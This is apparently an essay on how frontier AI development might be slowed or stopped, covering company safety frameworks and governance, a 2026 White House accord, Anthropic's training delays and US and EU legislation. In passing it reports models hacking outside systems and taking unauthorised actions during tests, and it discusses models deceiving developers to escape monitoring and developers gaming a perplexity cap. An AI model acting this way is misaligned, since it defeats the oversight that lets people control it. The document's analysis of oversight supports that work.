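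A technology is easier to stop when few organizations are building it. Congress had to stop only one airliner, and the Saami Council only one research group. But few builders are no guarantee of success, since Concorde also had few and was still built. Frontier AI meets this condition for now because it has few developers and few chipmakers. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* proposes restricting large training runs and also some AI research, because better methods could reduce the number of chips needed. The limits on research would be far harder to enforce than the limits on training runs.

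Visible sites can make a technology easier to stop. Cambridge residents knew where Harvard's laboratory was, and anyone could find a field of GM maize. France's reactors were just as visible, but the state built them despite large protests. AI is only partly visible, because the work inside a data centre is hard to check from outside. *The Closing Window* (2026) proposes moving all large groups of AI chips into monitored data centres and tracking new chips from the factory, so that governments could halt development if they decided it was too dangerous. Governments would have to set up this system before they needed to halt development.

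**Public money** makes a technology easier to stop only if the people who control the money are willing to stop it. The American supersonic airliner depended on Congress, and universities depend on public grants and goodwill, but public money also kept Concorde going. Frontier AI developers mostly raise money from investors and customers, as Stardust does, so legislators who wanted to stop them would have to pass a law instead of just refusing to fund them.

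**A substitute was available.** Supermarkets could sell ordinary soya, and chemists can make mirror molecules without mirror bacteria. The chemical company DuPont came to support a treaty against CFCs, the gases that damage the ozone layer, when it saw that it could profit from selling replacements. AI partly meets this condition. *The Closing Window* proposes a halt to new training that would let people keep using existing models. But there may be no substitute for what a more capable model could do, such as finding a cure that current models cannot.

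Maas adds that a technology is easier to abandon when it needs years of work before it earns anything. AI does not meet this condition, because companies can sell each new model and use the money to train the next. Scientists also have the most influence when a field is small and young, as biologists did in 1974, but many thousands of people have now built careers in AI.

AI may also require more complete restraint than these technologies did. Building half as many nuclear plants produces roughly half as much waste, so even partial restraint helps. But AI Impacts points out that a single powerful AI system might endanger the whole world, in which case restraint as successful as that on nuclear power would not be enough.

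A temporary halt could still be valuable if people used the time well. The 1974 pause on some recombinant DNA experiments lasted about seven months, and biologists used it to work out which experiments were dangerous and how to contain them. An AI pause of the same length would be less useful if it ended before anyone knew how to make the next model safe.

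## Do companies' own promises and structures bind them?

Frontier AI development is hard for outsiders to stop, so much depends on whether the companies can restrain themselves. They have published rules for when they will hold a model back, and they have given people other than the chief executive some power to intervene. These rules and powers bind a company only if it cannot easily change them when they hurt its business.

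### How a safety framework works

A safety framework is a company's published policy for handling dangers from its AI models. It specifies a level of danger, a test for whether a model has reached that level, and what the company must do if it has. Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023, and OpenAI followed in December with its Preparedness Framework.

Anthropic, for example, set one threshold at a model that could significantly help someone with a basic technical background make a biological weapon. If testers find that a new model gives this kind of help, or cannot rule it out, the company has to protect the model better against theft and block dangerous answers more strictly. Anthropic took these steps with Claude Opus 4 in May 2025 because it could not rule out the danger, so a framework can impose a burden on a company. But about a week earlier, Anthropic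 had narrowed the rule on theft so that it no longer covered sophisticated insiders.

Anthropic could do this because companies can amend their own frameworks. Its board approved changes after consulting a body called the Long-Term Benefit Trust. Under OpenAI's 2025 framework, an internal safety group makes recommendations, the chief executive or a delegate decides, and the board can reverse the decision. Nobody outside either company has to agree. A California law now requires large developers to follow the frameworks they publish, but the companies still write them.

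### How the promises changed

Anthropic's first policy committed it to pause training if its models became more dangerous than its safety measures could handle. The only exception was for an extreme emergency, such as a rogue state building AI so recklessly that a global catastrophe was imminent.

A footnote in the October 2024 version added a much broader exception. Anthropic might lower its safeguards if another developer passed a danger threshold, or was about to, without equivalent ones, because Anthropic's model would then add little to the total risk. Anthropic promised that if it did so, it would admit how large the overall risk was and press the US government to regulate.

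In February 2026 Anthropic dropped its general promise to pause unilaterally. The new policy separates what Anthropic will do alone from what it thinks the whole industry should do. It still provides for a delay if Anthropic has a significant lead and sees a significant risk of catastrophe, but this wouldn't apply in a close race. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, told TIME that stopping "wouldn't actually help anyone" and that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead", as quoted by Futurism, a technology news site.

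OpenAI's first framework allowed it to release a model only if the remaining risk was "medium" or lower, and to keep developing one only if the risk was "high" or lower. The April 2025 version instead requires safeguards that are good enough for the model's abilities. It also lets OpenAI relax its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI would first have to confirm that the danger had changed, announce the adjustment publicly, and judge that it did not meaningfully add to the overall risk.

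The same version required OpenAI to halt development of a model with "critical" abilities until it had specified adequate safeguards. OpenAI judged that Astra had reached this level in cybersecurity but still planned to release it broadly. Its safeguards may well have been adequate by then, but OpenAI itself wrote the rule, ran the assessment and decided that the safeguards were good enough.

These exceptions are defensible because a careful company that stops may only make room for a careless one. If a company knows it will not keep a promise, it is also better to withdraw it openly. And a strict rule can tempt a company to conclude that its model is just below the threshold. But the exceptions apply when competition is fiercest, which is when outsiders most need the promise. If every company may relax its safeguards when another does, the least careful one can set the standard for all of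 them.

### Who could overrule the chief executive?

Until 2025, a nonprofit controlled OpenAI. The board's duty was to the nonprofit's mission rather than to investors, and it could dismiss the chief executive. When the board dismissed Sam Altman in November 2023, it said he had not been consistently candid with its members.

Microsoft, OpenAI's largest investor, had no seat on the board, but it offered jobs to Altman and to any staff who wanted to follow. More than 700 of about 770 employees signed a letter threatening to leave. Many also expected to sell shares in a deal that valued the company at about $86 billion. The board could not run an AI company without its staff and computers, so it gave way. Three of the four directors who had voted to remove Altman left the board.

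In October 2025 OpenAI turned its business into a public benefit corporation, a company that may pursue a social purpose as well as profit. OpenAI's nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, kept about 26% of the shares and the right to appoint and remove the company's directors. Sam Altman, the chief executive, can stop a project, and the directors can remove him. However, the two boards had almost the same members when the new structure began, so the Foundation provided little independent oversight.

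Under OpenAI's agreement with Delaware's attorney general, the Foundation's safety committee can require safeguards and even halt a release. The agreement is stronger than a promise on a website because a public official can try to enforce it. But halting a release does not stop the company from using the model internally.

Anthropic divides power between a trust and its seven co-founders, according to the filing it made on 26 October 2026 to sell shares to the public. The Long-Term Benefit Trust has the right to elect a majority of the board, and its trustees may not directly hold company stock. On almost everything else, a single share held through the founders' holding company carries 50.1% of the vote. The founders keep that control even if they give away most of their wealth, as they have pledged to do. They lose it if the number of founders in the holding company stays below three for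 90 days.

Dario Amodei can therefore stop a project at Anthropic, as he did in November. If he refused to stop one, the board could replace him, and the trustees could choose directors who would. Ordinary shareholders have almost no say, which protects Anthropic from investors who want it to speed up but also from those who think it is being reckless.

The trust's power has no end date, though it can be amended. Nobody knows how well it would hold up in a serious dispute. Like the trustees, OpenAI's independent directors in 2023 had no shares to protect, but that did not help them when the staff opposed them. Trustees who wanted to stop a popular chief executive would probably need some support inside the company.

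### The White House accord

The companies have also made promises together, notably in the White House Accord on Super Intelligence of 29 September 2026. Mascellino lists the signatories as Sundar Pichai for Google, Amodei for Anthropic, Mark Zuckerberg for Meta, Greg Brockman for OpenAI, Elon Musk for xAI and Jensen Huang for NVIDIA. The accord calls for four layers of control:

1. Internal controls monitor what a model can do, and whether it behaves as intended, during training and use.
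2. An internal team checks that these controls work and that staff fix any problems.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator checks them too.
4. An independent committee of the board receives reports from all of these people and makes sure that the company acts on them.

This is a sensible way to find problems. But none of the layers sets a level of danger at which a company must stop, and the accord creates no new regulatory requirements. Trump called it "morally binding". Amodei told reporters it was only "a start", while Trump's adviser David Sacks treated it as the companies "accepting responsibility", according to Basu. Tom Wheeler, a former head of the US communications regulator, objects that the accord lets the companies define the scope and scale of their own oversight (Wheeler, 2026, *Trump’s ‘morally binding’ AI pact is not enough*).

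Internal checks also depend on managers who listen. Basu notes that on the day of the signing, *The New York Times* reported that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems. A board committee that received those warnings directly might have acted on them, so the fourth layer could help, but the accord lets the company choose the committee.

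### A regulator without a government

In July 2026 the Trump administration was considering an independent body to vet AI models with help from the industry, according to Claims Journal's *US Considers Creating Finra-Like Watchdog to Vet Top AI Models* (2026). The body would be modelled on FINRA, the private organisation that regulates American stockbrokers. The plan stalled. In *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动*, the financial journalist 李 relays a report that Zuckerberg and Huang had publicly opposed it, and that the White House then told Google, OpenAI and Anthropic to agree on standards among themselves first.

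Those three companies now plan to create a Standards Authority for Frontier AI by early 2027, without government oversight. Stan (2026), in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI*, reports that the authority would set standards for testing models before release and reporting safety incidents, and would certify outside auditors. All three tasks are useful because developers now document their tests inconsistently.

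The plan is vaguer about the authority's powers. Stan found no account of how the authority would enforce its rules. 李 adds that the authority's founders had not settled who would have to join or whether it would test models itself. The founders did not expect Meta or most developers of open models to be in the first round of assessments. Some people in the industry also fear that the authority could become a barrier to newcomers.

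FINRA has powers that the new authority would lack. American law requires nearly all stockbrokers who deal with the public to belong to it, so a broker it expels usually cannot stay in business. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), a government agency, approves most of FINRA's rules and can overturn its penalties. Austin argues that self-regulation works for stockbrokers only because the SEC oversees it. An AI company that disliked a ruling by the new authority could presumably leave and continue training.

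### Why rivals cannot simply agree to slow down

American antitrust law forbids agreements between rivals that unreasonably restrain trade. Courts treat an agreement to limit output much like an agreement to fix prices. If two AI companies agree to delay their next models, their customers wait longer for a better product and can't get one elsewhere, which is the kind of harm the law is meant to prevent.

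Safety is a weak defence in antitrust cases. In 1978 a society of engineers argued before the US Supreme Court that it had forbidden its members to compete on price because cheap engineering could endanger the public. The court replied that such arguments should be made to Congress, which can exempt an industry from the law.

Companies run less legal risk by agreeing on how to test models than by agreeing to limit their capability, because each company can still decide when to release its own model. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has proposed a joint capability limit based partly on perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, which falls as models improve. Developers would promise not to go below a certain perplexity until they could understand and monitor AI behaviour well enough. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity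 as a pacing proposal*, think this would help but warn that developers could cheat. They point out that a model could be extremely capable without ever using the letter Z. It would predict ordinary text badly, so its perplexity would make it look weaker than it was.

The accord may reduce the legal risk a little, since it has the companies meet regularly to set safety standards. Austin calls this "a soft antitrust waiver", but notes that the administration could still use antitrust law against any coordination it dislikes, especially a slowdown. Customers can also sue despite a president's approval, as some did in September. Anthropic has asked for a "lawful, verifiable, effective mechanism for coordinated pacing", according to Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026). A company can avoid most of this legal trouble by acting alone, as Anthropic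 has now tried to do.

### The six-week delay

Anthropic first slowed down in the summer of 2026, after its models took unauthorised actions during security tests. Nolan (2026) reports that the company paused some training for several weeks while it added real-time monitoring and strengthened the closed environments in which it tests models. It also moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work. These measures were substantial, but the public heard about the pause only at the start of September.

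On 30 November Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed the pretraining of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Pretraining is the first and usually largest stage of training, in which a model learns from a huge amount of data. Anthropic delayed it mainly to protect the model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model, which a thief could copy) and to improve the model's alignment. Amodei said that no incident had prompted the delay and that it could last longer if necessary.

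*Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reports that Anthropic had also paused model launches and brought in embedded evaluators, outside examiners with access close to an employee's. As an experiment, the company will also wait 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier before using it to help improve future models. Amodei wants legislation to require a wait of 60 to 90 days.

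The AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI development, estimated how long these steps would delay dangerous AI capabilities. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, estimates that the six-week pretraining delay would postpone them by a median of only two to three days, though Lifland thinks the model slightly underestimates the effect. The effect is small largely because Anthropic's other research continues during the delay, and its researchers can apply what they learn once pretraining begins.

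The 14-day wait could matter more if Anthropic kept to it with every new model. Lifland estimates that this would delay the full automation of AI research by about two weeks and the automation of nearly all office work by about four. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, estimate that a 14-day wait would delay superintelligence by 37 days, but they used the AI Futures Project's own forecasting model, so their figure is not independent confirmation. They explain that researchers would lose little during each wait because they could keep using the previous model, which would be only slightly worse.

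Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. He and Lifland can both be right, because a six-week delay may use up a large part of Anthropic's lead while postponing the danger to everyone else by less than a week. In an earlier essay, which Gould and Bostock quote, Amodei argued that "an extra year or two" could greatly reduce the risk. No company is likely to gain that much time alone if it must give up so much of its lead for less than a week.

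However, the delay was not mainly meant to postpone dangerous capabilities, and it could be worthwhile even if it postponed nothing, provided Anthropic used the six weeks to make its next model much harder to steal. Outsiders cannot easily tell whether it did. One reader of StanislavKrym (2026), *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*, asked whether Anthropic might have finished one round of pretraining and moved its computers to the next stage of work, as it would have done anyway. Another replied that an employee would probably expose such a trick. An embedded evaluator could find out what happened and tell the public, if free to do so.

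Anthropic's shares rose about 8% in early trading after the announcement, according to a Reuters report cited by Parekh (2026) in *AI*. Share prices move for many reasons, but this is some evidence that a company can announce a short delay without investors punishing it.

### Can one company pull the others along?

Amodei bases his case for these voluntary steps on his "Race to the Top", in which rivals copy good practice. He stresses that this does not mean rushing to build safe AI before somebody else builds unsafe AI. Anthropic publishes its safety methods so that others can adopt them, and its risk analyses so that the public can judge the industry better. Amodei admits a "real tension", because leading gives a company more influence over its rivals but also speeds up the whole field.

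The record partly supports him. OpenAI published a framework three months after Anthropic did, and Google DeepMind followed in May 2024. In September 2026 Anthropic committed to embedded evaluators, and less than three weeks later all six signatories of the accord endorsed outside evaluation. Other pressures, including the summer's hacking incidents, may explain much of this. But companies can copy one another's exceptions as well as their safeguards. OpenAI added its clause about competitors six months after Anthropic did, and Anthropic later cited competition when it dropped its promise to pause.

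Amodei also says that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely. He may be sincere, but the decision would depend on the beliefs of people who have spent years and billions of dollars acting on the opposite view. Embedded evaluators could provide a second opinion.

The media scholar Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, doubts that evaluators invited by Anthropic would constrain the company much. Amodei compares them to the government supervisors who work inside banks. Karpf replies that banks admit supervisors because the law requires it, and that the supervisors are backed by the threat of large fines. Anthropic can ask the evaluators it invites to leave.

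Pay is another problem. Karpf has seen Anthropic advertise entry-level jobs at around $400,000 a year. If evaluators earn a fifth as much as the company employees they work beside, he expects many of them to apply for jobs there, and they may hesitate to criticise a future employer. If they earn the same, the money will probably come from people with a stake in the industry. He compares the arrangement to Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that approved Enron's books before the energy company collapsed in 2001.

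The Enron comparison supports a slightly different conclusion from Karpf's. American law already required Enron to have an outside auditor, so legal force alone was not enough. Enron chose Arthur Andersen and paid it about $25 million for auditing in 2000, plus $27 million for other work that Enron could have taken elsewhere. After the scandal, Congress created a public body to inspect auditors and restricted the other services they could sell to companies they audit. AI evaluators would need similar protection. Someone other than the company should choose and pay them, and they should be able to publish their findings without the company's permission.

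Voluntary evaluators are still better than none, since they can discover things outsiders would otherwise never learn. But they depend on staff speaking to them frankly, and in October 2026 OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers in a dispute that, by one researcher's account, involved communication with an outside evaluator. Even a fully informed evaluator can only report a danger, and the company still decides whether to stop.

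## What can legislators and regulators make a company do?

A company can rewrite its own safety framework or dismiss its evaluators, but it cannot repeal a law. The weakest laws only require a company to disclose what it is doing. Stronger ones require outside tests, make the company pay for harm, let officials block a model, or require approval in advance. The strongest limit how fast a company may develop AI or ban it from building certain systems.

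A law's effect also depends on what triggers it, who has to prove what, which company decisions it covers, and what happens to a company that breaks it. In December 2026, American law on frontier AI still consisted mostly of disclosure rules. Stronger powers existed in Europe or were proposed in bills that Congress had not passed.

### Disclosure

California's SB 53 took effect in January 2026. Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law* calls it the first enforceable American framework for the most advanced AI systems. It covers models that took more than 10^26 calculations to train, and it places its heaviest duties on developers with over $500 million in annual revenue. These developers must publish a safety framework and follow it. When they release a new model, they must also publish a summary of the catastrophic risks they assessed. About every three months, they must send the state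 a summary of any risks they have assessed from using their models internally. The state receives only information from these reports.

Developers must report a "critical safety incident" within 15 days, or within 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger. Under the narrow definition of such an incident, losing control of a model counts only if someone dies or is injured. A model that deceives its developer to escape monitoring can count without an injury, but only if the deception makes a catastrophe materially more likely. A developer whose model broke into another company's computers might therefore have nothing to report. A federal draft bill of June 2026 dropped the requirement of actual harm but left out deception, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*.

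Under SB 53, California's attorney general has to prove a violation in court, and the maximum penalty is $1 million per violation. A company with revenue of $50 billion a year takes in that much in about ten minutes. The campaign group Americans for Responsible Innovation adds in *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025) that the law gives officials no emergency power if they learn that a catastrophe is imminent.

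New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, is similar but slightly stricter. Developers must report an incident within 72 hours, and a repeat violation can cost $3 million. The version the legislature first passed, in June 2025, would also have forbidden a company to release a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul negotiated amendments that removed this ban, so the final act is another disclosure law.

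The European Union's AI Act requires developers of the largest general-purpose models to report serious incidents to the European Commission's AI Office, but the definition of a serious incident is disputed. LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We’re Lucky* says that OpenAI did not report a May 2026 incident involving RubyGems, a public library of software. OpenAI has not said whether it reported a June 2026 breach of an Australian government health portal.

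Published promises also give the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the American consumer protection agency, something to enforce. The FTC can act against deceptive practices, meaning claims likely to mislead reasonable customers about something that matters to them. If a company publishes a safety framework and quietly ignores it, the agency could argue that the framework was deceptive. It can also act against unfair practices, meaning those likely to cause substantial harm that consumers cannot reasonably avoid and that the benefits do not outweigh.

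CBS News reported in October 2026 that the FTC had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI, reportedly for documents about safety incidents, safeguards and privacy policies. Later that month, according to Axios, the agency demanded testimony from Anthropic executives. Subpoenas can uncover facts that a company has not published. But the FTC has to prove its case, usually cannot fine a company for a first offence, and does not review models before release. The rule on deception also does not stop a company from taking a huge risk if it is honest about doing so.

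### Outside testing

An outside tester can find dangers that a company missed or played down. The US Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tests new models, but only under voluntary agreements with developers. Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) reports that Google, Microsoft and xAI signed in May 2026, while OpenAI and Anthropic have had agreements since 2024. The Star's *US to assess new AI models before their release* (2026) quotes CAISI's description of the work as "pre-deployment evaluations and targeted research".

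President Trump's executive order of 2 June added a separate process for models with strong hacking abilities. The order gave the Treasury, the National Security Agency and other agencies until 1 August to create a classified way of measuring these abilities, which they would use to decide which models count as "covered frontier models" (Akin Gump, *Trump Administration and House Lawmakers Launch New AI Governance Initiatives*). Developers can submit a model for testing up to 30 days before release (Goryachev, 2026, *The White House AI Framework Is Voluntary*). The White House went through the framework with several companies in August but would not publish it (Forlini, 2026, *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework*).

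Federal review before release is formally voluntary. It begins when a developer submits a model, and there is no penalty for refusing. Refusing may still be unwise, because the government had already used export controls to block two of Anthropic's models. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) describes a proposed licensing law as "in effect formalizing" what the administration already does. But while the framework stays secret, outsiders cannot check whether the government is being too strict or too lenient.

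The White House is also trying to make companies hire their own testers. On 3 December, its AI task force met the six companies that had signed the September accord and set the first deadlines. *Trump's AI Task Force Gives Six Tech Giants Until Dec 31* (Faisal, 2026) reports that each company must form an internal safety monitoring team and hire an external auditor by 31 December. Dates for control standards and board reviews follow in January, according to *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026). The accord remains "nonbinding", according to a Semafor report quoted in Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026), and a company that misses a deadline faces no penalty.

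An auditor that a company picks and pays has a reason to please it, as Enron's did. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026), safety claims about AI still rest entirely on tests by companies or by vendors they select. The paper proposes a separate body to accredit and fund the testers. Andrew Freedman, who runs the organisation Fathom, makes a reasonable case for private testing in a statement carried by Capitol Releases. He argues that competing private verifiers could keep up with AI better than fixed rules can, provided they are accountable for real-world outcomes.

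Competition among testers helps only if it makes them more accurate, and testers chosen by developers may compete to be lenient instead. ARI's *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance* therefore proposes that the government do the testing at first and approve any private testers who later take over. That order seems better because so few companies need testing. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) counts roughly five frontier laboratories and suggests that government testing could be faster and more independent than testing by a new private industry.

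### Liability

Under ordinary American negligence law, someone injured by an AI system can sue the developer but must prove that the developer's carelessness caused the injury. That is hard when the evidence is on the developer's computers. A European directive that member states must apply from 9 December 2026 makes such claims easier to prove by treating software as a product. The victim has to show that the product was defective, but not that the maker was careless, and a court may presume a defect if the technology makes one too difficult to prove.

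Liability can influence every decision a company makes, including those about training and internal use, without an official having to approve each one. But it works only through the fear of paying damages, and a company cannot pay for a catastrophe that costs more than it owns. Liability is better suited to smaller harms, such as a hacked network. The SAFE AI Act, a bipartisan draft released in the House in December 2026, would make developers liable for unintended actions their models take against third parties. This would give a company a clearer claim if an AI agent broke into its servers.

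A duty of care also requires companies to take reasonable precautions, but officials can enforce it before anyone is hurt. In September 2026, senators discussed a duty of care that would have let the commerce secretary demand proof that a developer was taking reasonable steps to prevent harm, according to Reuters' *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks* (2026). This would have moved some of the burden of proof from the victim to the company.

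### The power to block a model

Since 2 August 2026 the European Commission has been able to test the largest general-purpose models itself and to order a company to restrict, withdraw or recall one. It can fine a company up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with $50 billion in revenue, 3% is $1.5 billion, or about 11 days' sales. Bloomberg reported on 4 December that the Commission planned to open formal investigations of Anthropic and OpenAI over the hacking incidents during their tests. Some lawyers think the law doesn't apply to such testing because of an exemption for research.

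Whether a power to block a model is useful depends largely on the burden of proof. In October 2026, Politico published details of a confidential bill that Anthropic had been showing to members of Congress. As summarised in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026), the bill would let the government block a model only if it posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or of doing more than $1 billion in damage. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model that evaded its developer's control.

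Those numbers match the ones in California's SB 53, where they define the risks that a company has to assess and disclose. Anthropic's draft instead uses them to define what the government has to show before it can act, and The Next Web reported that it would have to show this to a court. If tests suggested a 5% chance that releasing a model would lead to a mass killing within two years, the risk would be above the limit of about 3% in the earlier worked example, so society should refuse it. But a judge might well decide that the danger was not imminent.

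The Senate negotiators considered the opposite arrangement, in which the government would block a model and the company could then challenge the decision in federal court (Stan, 2026, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*). The model would presumably stay off the market during the case, so a mistake would cost the company money instead of exposing everyone else to the risk. The talks had stalled by the end of September (Everett and Gold, 2026, *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*).

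An order to stop also works only if the company can obey it. The AI Kill Switch Act, which a Democrat and a Republican introduced in July 2026, would require developers to keep the technical ability to slow, suspend or shut down their most powerful systems (Office of Congressman Ted Lieu, 2026, *REPS LIEU AND MORAN INTRODUCE BILL TO REQUIRE KILL SWITCH*). Developers can't do that to copies of a model that people have already downloaded, so the government has to act before a company releases an open model.

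### Prior approval

Drug companies already need approval before they can sell a drug. Requiring the same for models has its biggest advantage over a power to block them when officials are slow or short of staff, because a dangerous model then stays off the market until they review it, instead of being released before they act.

Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal proposed something close to this in September 2025. Their bill would create a Department of Energy testing programme for models trained with more than a set amount of computing power. Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI* reports that developers would have to take part before offering their models to the market. Developers that broke the rule would be fined at least $1 million a day. For the company with $50 billion in annual revenue, a year of fines at the minimum rate would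 be less than 1% of revenue, so a very successful model might be worth the fine.

Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act, introduced on 3 December 2026, would create a full licensing system. Independent organisations would test each model, and the company could not release it without approval. Schiff had argued in *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands* (2026) that independent monitors should be compulsory for every company, because voluntary monitoring covers only the companies that agree to it.

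The main practical objection to requiring models to pass tests before release is staffing. The Institute for Security and Technology warns that such a requirement would bind companies only as far as CAISI's capacity allows. If CAISI had too few experts, it would have to delay good models or approve bad ones without looking closely, and companies would press for approval. CAISI also has a weak legal basis. Unless Congress establishes it in law, a president can shrink or close it. In June 2026 a House committee advanced a bill to establish it and authorise its funding (Roll Call, 2026, *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science*).

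### Limits on pace

None of the American or European laws described so far limits how fast a company may improve its models. Interest in such limits has grown because AI now does more of the research that produces better AI. If each model speeds up work on the next, a process called recursive self-improvement, progress could become too fast for people to supervise.

According to Hashim and colleagues, the SAFE AI Act would be the first federal bill to address it directly. Under the bill, CAISI could hold companies to "bounds on the rate of growth in capabilities" or limits on development inputs such as computing power. It could also require "meaningful human oversight", which Hashim and colleagues think would let it ban fully automated AI research. Amodei has called for "speed limits" with the same aim. He also wants companies to wait 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model in their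 own research, which would slow them down too.

On 7 December 2026, California legislators proposed a temporary moratorium on self-improving AI and emergency shutdown plans for unsafe systems (KTVU, 2026, *California senators introduce 'landmark' AI bills*). A more modest federal bill, the Self-Improving AI Monitoring Act, would have CAISI track how much AI research AI systems do by themselves, according to the Office of Congressman Whitesides.

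These limits are hard to write well. Officials can count chips, but a company with better methods can build a stronger model with the same number. A cap on capabilities avoids this problem but needs a test that companies cannot cheat. Requiring human oversight can also achieve little if a researcher just clicks "approve" on a thousand AI-designed experiments a day. The waiting period is probably the best place to start, because a regulator could check from a company's computer records whether it had used a model too early.

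### Prohibition

The EU already prohibits some uses of AI, such as rating people on their social behaviour in ways that lead to unjustified treatment. Fines can reach 7% of worldwide turnover. In the US, a bill from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar would ban superintelligence altogether and pause advanced AI development until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence had written safety rules (Roll Call, *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders*, 2026). Companies would then have to submit plans before development and get approval before release.

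The bill also bans "superintelligence precursor characteristics", which include an AI system's ability to deceive people, modify itself, or help design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons. This is a sensible attempt to stop companies before they reach superintelligence, but many existing models can deceive people to some degree. Without a threshold for that ability, the ban could cover models already on sale. The Alliance for Secure AI, which campaigns for AI safety, praised the sponsors but called for "a more measured approach".

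A domestic ban might also push development abroad. A company could escape a rule about training by moving its computing to another country, whereas a rule about release applies wherever the customers are, so the EU can enforce its rules on an American company that wants to sell in Europe. A sudden exodus is unlikely, because companies would need enormous numbers of advanced chips abroad and the United States can restrict their export. Over several years, though, companies could build their new data centres elsewhere. Casar acknowledged that some people oppose a compulsory pause at home without an international agreement, and the bill would direct the new department to seek such an agreement.

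### The proposals compared

Hashim and colleagues identify three serious frontier AI bills before Congress in December 2026: MONITOR, SAFE, and a revised version of the FRONTIER Act from Representative Lori Trahan. All three would give a regulator in the Commerce Department the power to block dangerous models.

| Proposal | From | Main powers | Who would test | Earliest decision it could stop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
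| FRONTIER Act (revised) | Trahan (Democrat) | Evaluations and a power to block, but no binding federal safety standards | Independent organisations | Release |
| MONITOR Act | Schiff (Democrat) | Licensing | Independent organisations | Release |
| SAFE AI Act (draft) | Jacobs and Beyer (Democrats), Maloy (Republican) | Binding standards, power to block, liability, limits on pace | Government evaluators inside companies | Development, through limits on pace |
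| AI Risk Evaluation Act | Hawley (Republican), Blumenthal (Democrat) | Compulsory testing | Department of Energy | Release |
| Superintelligence ban | Sanders (independent), Casar (Democrat) | Prohibition, pause, approval | New federal department | Development |
| Leaked draft | Anthropic | Evaluations, and a power to block if risk is imminent | Registered evaluators, whom developers may pay | Release or use |
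| Five principles | Amodei | Risk assessment, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, speed limits, pacing | Outside testers and embedded evaluators | Training |

Two of these proposals come from the industry, which raises the problem of regulatory capture, the bending of rules to suit the companies they are meant to control. The White House adviser David Sacks used that phrase for Amodei's November plan, according to Axios. But the two proposals should be judged differently, because waiting periods and a power to block training would restrict Anthropic as much as anyone, while the leaked draft would protect Anthropic from the government by setting a high bar for blocking a model. The draft would also let developers pay their evaluators, as long as the payment did not depend on the results. Its requirement that evaluators report an imminent danger within 72 hours of finishing their assessment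 is a good rule, but an evaluator who hoped for another contract might hesitate to call a danger imminent.

### Should national law override state law?

The leaked draft would also have overridden, or preempted, some state AI laws. The Next Web reported that Anthropic later called this wording "not precise enough" and said it would be rewritten. Preemption divided Congress before any of these bills did. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99–1 to remove a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws from a budget bill. That December, Trump signed an order for a national AI policy and told the Justice Department to challenge state laws in court. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* notes that states have continued to pass AI laws anyway.

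In June 2026 Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan released a draft of the Great American AI Act, which would have overridden state laws on AI model development for three years (Roll Call, 2026, *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*). In July they turned its safety rules into the original FRONTIER Act. Scott Peters, a cosponsor, praised that act for setting uniform standards instead of fifty different ones (Office of Congressman Obernolte, 2026, *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act*).

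Peters's argument is reasonable, because a model released in Texas can harm people in Ohio, and fifty different tests would waste the time of the few people able to run them. Yet Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, judged the June draft the best federal framework yet proposed but thought its sweeping preemption made it "net-negative as written". In September, ARI (2026) and a coalition including Consumer Reports and Common Cause urged senators not to trade strong state laws for weaker federal ones. They wanted a federal minimum that states could exceed.

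Opponents of overriding state laws have gained ground. None of the three main bills in December would override stronger state laws, which Hashim and colleagues call "a remarkable shift in what's politically acceptable". Congress could still override them, since any bill needs votes from lawmakers who want uniform rules. Newsweek's *California Unveils AI Bills as States Tighten Rules* (2026) warns that the June draft, if Congress revived and passed it, could conflict with California's newest proposals. A fair compromise would override a state rule only once a federal rule at least as strict was in force. Otherwise companies could go months or years with no binding rule.

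### One dangerous model under three laws

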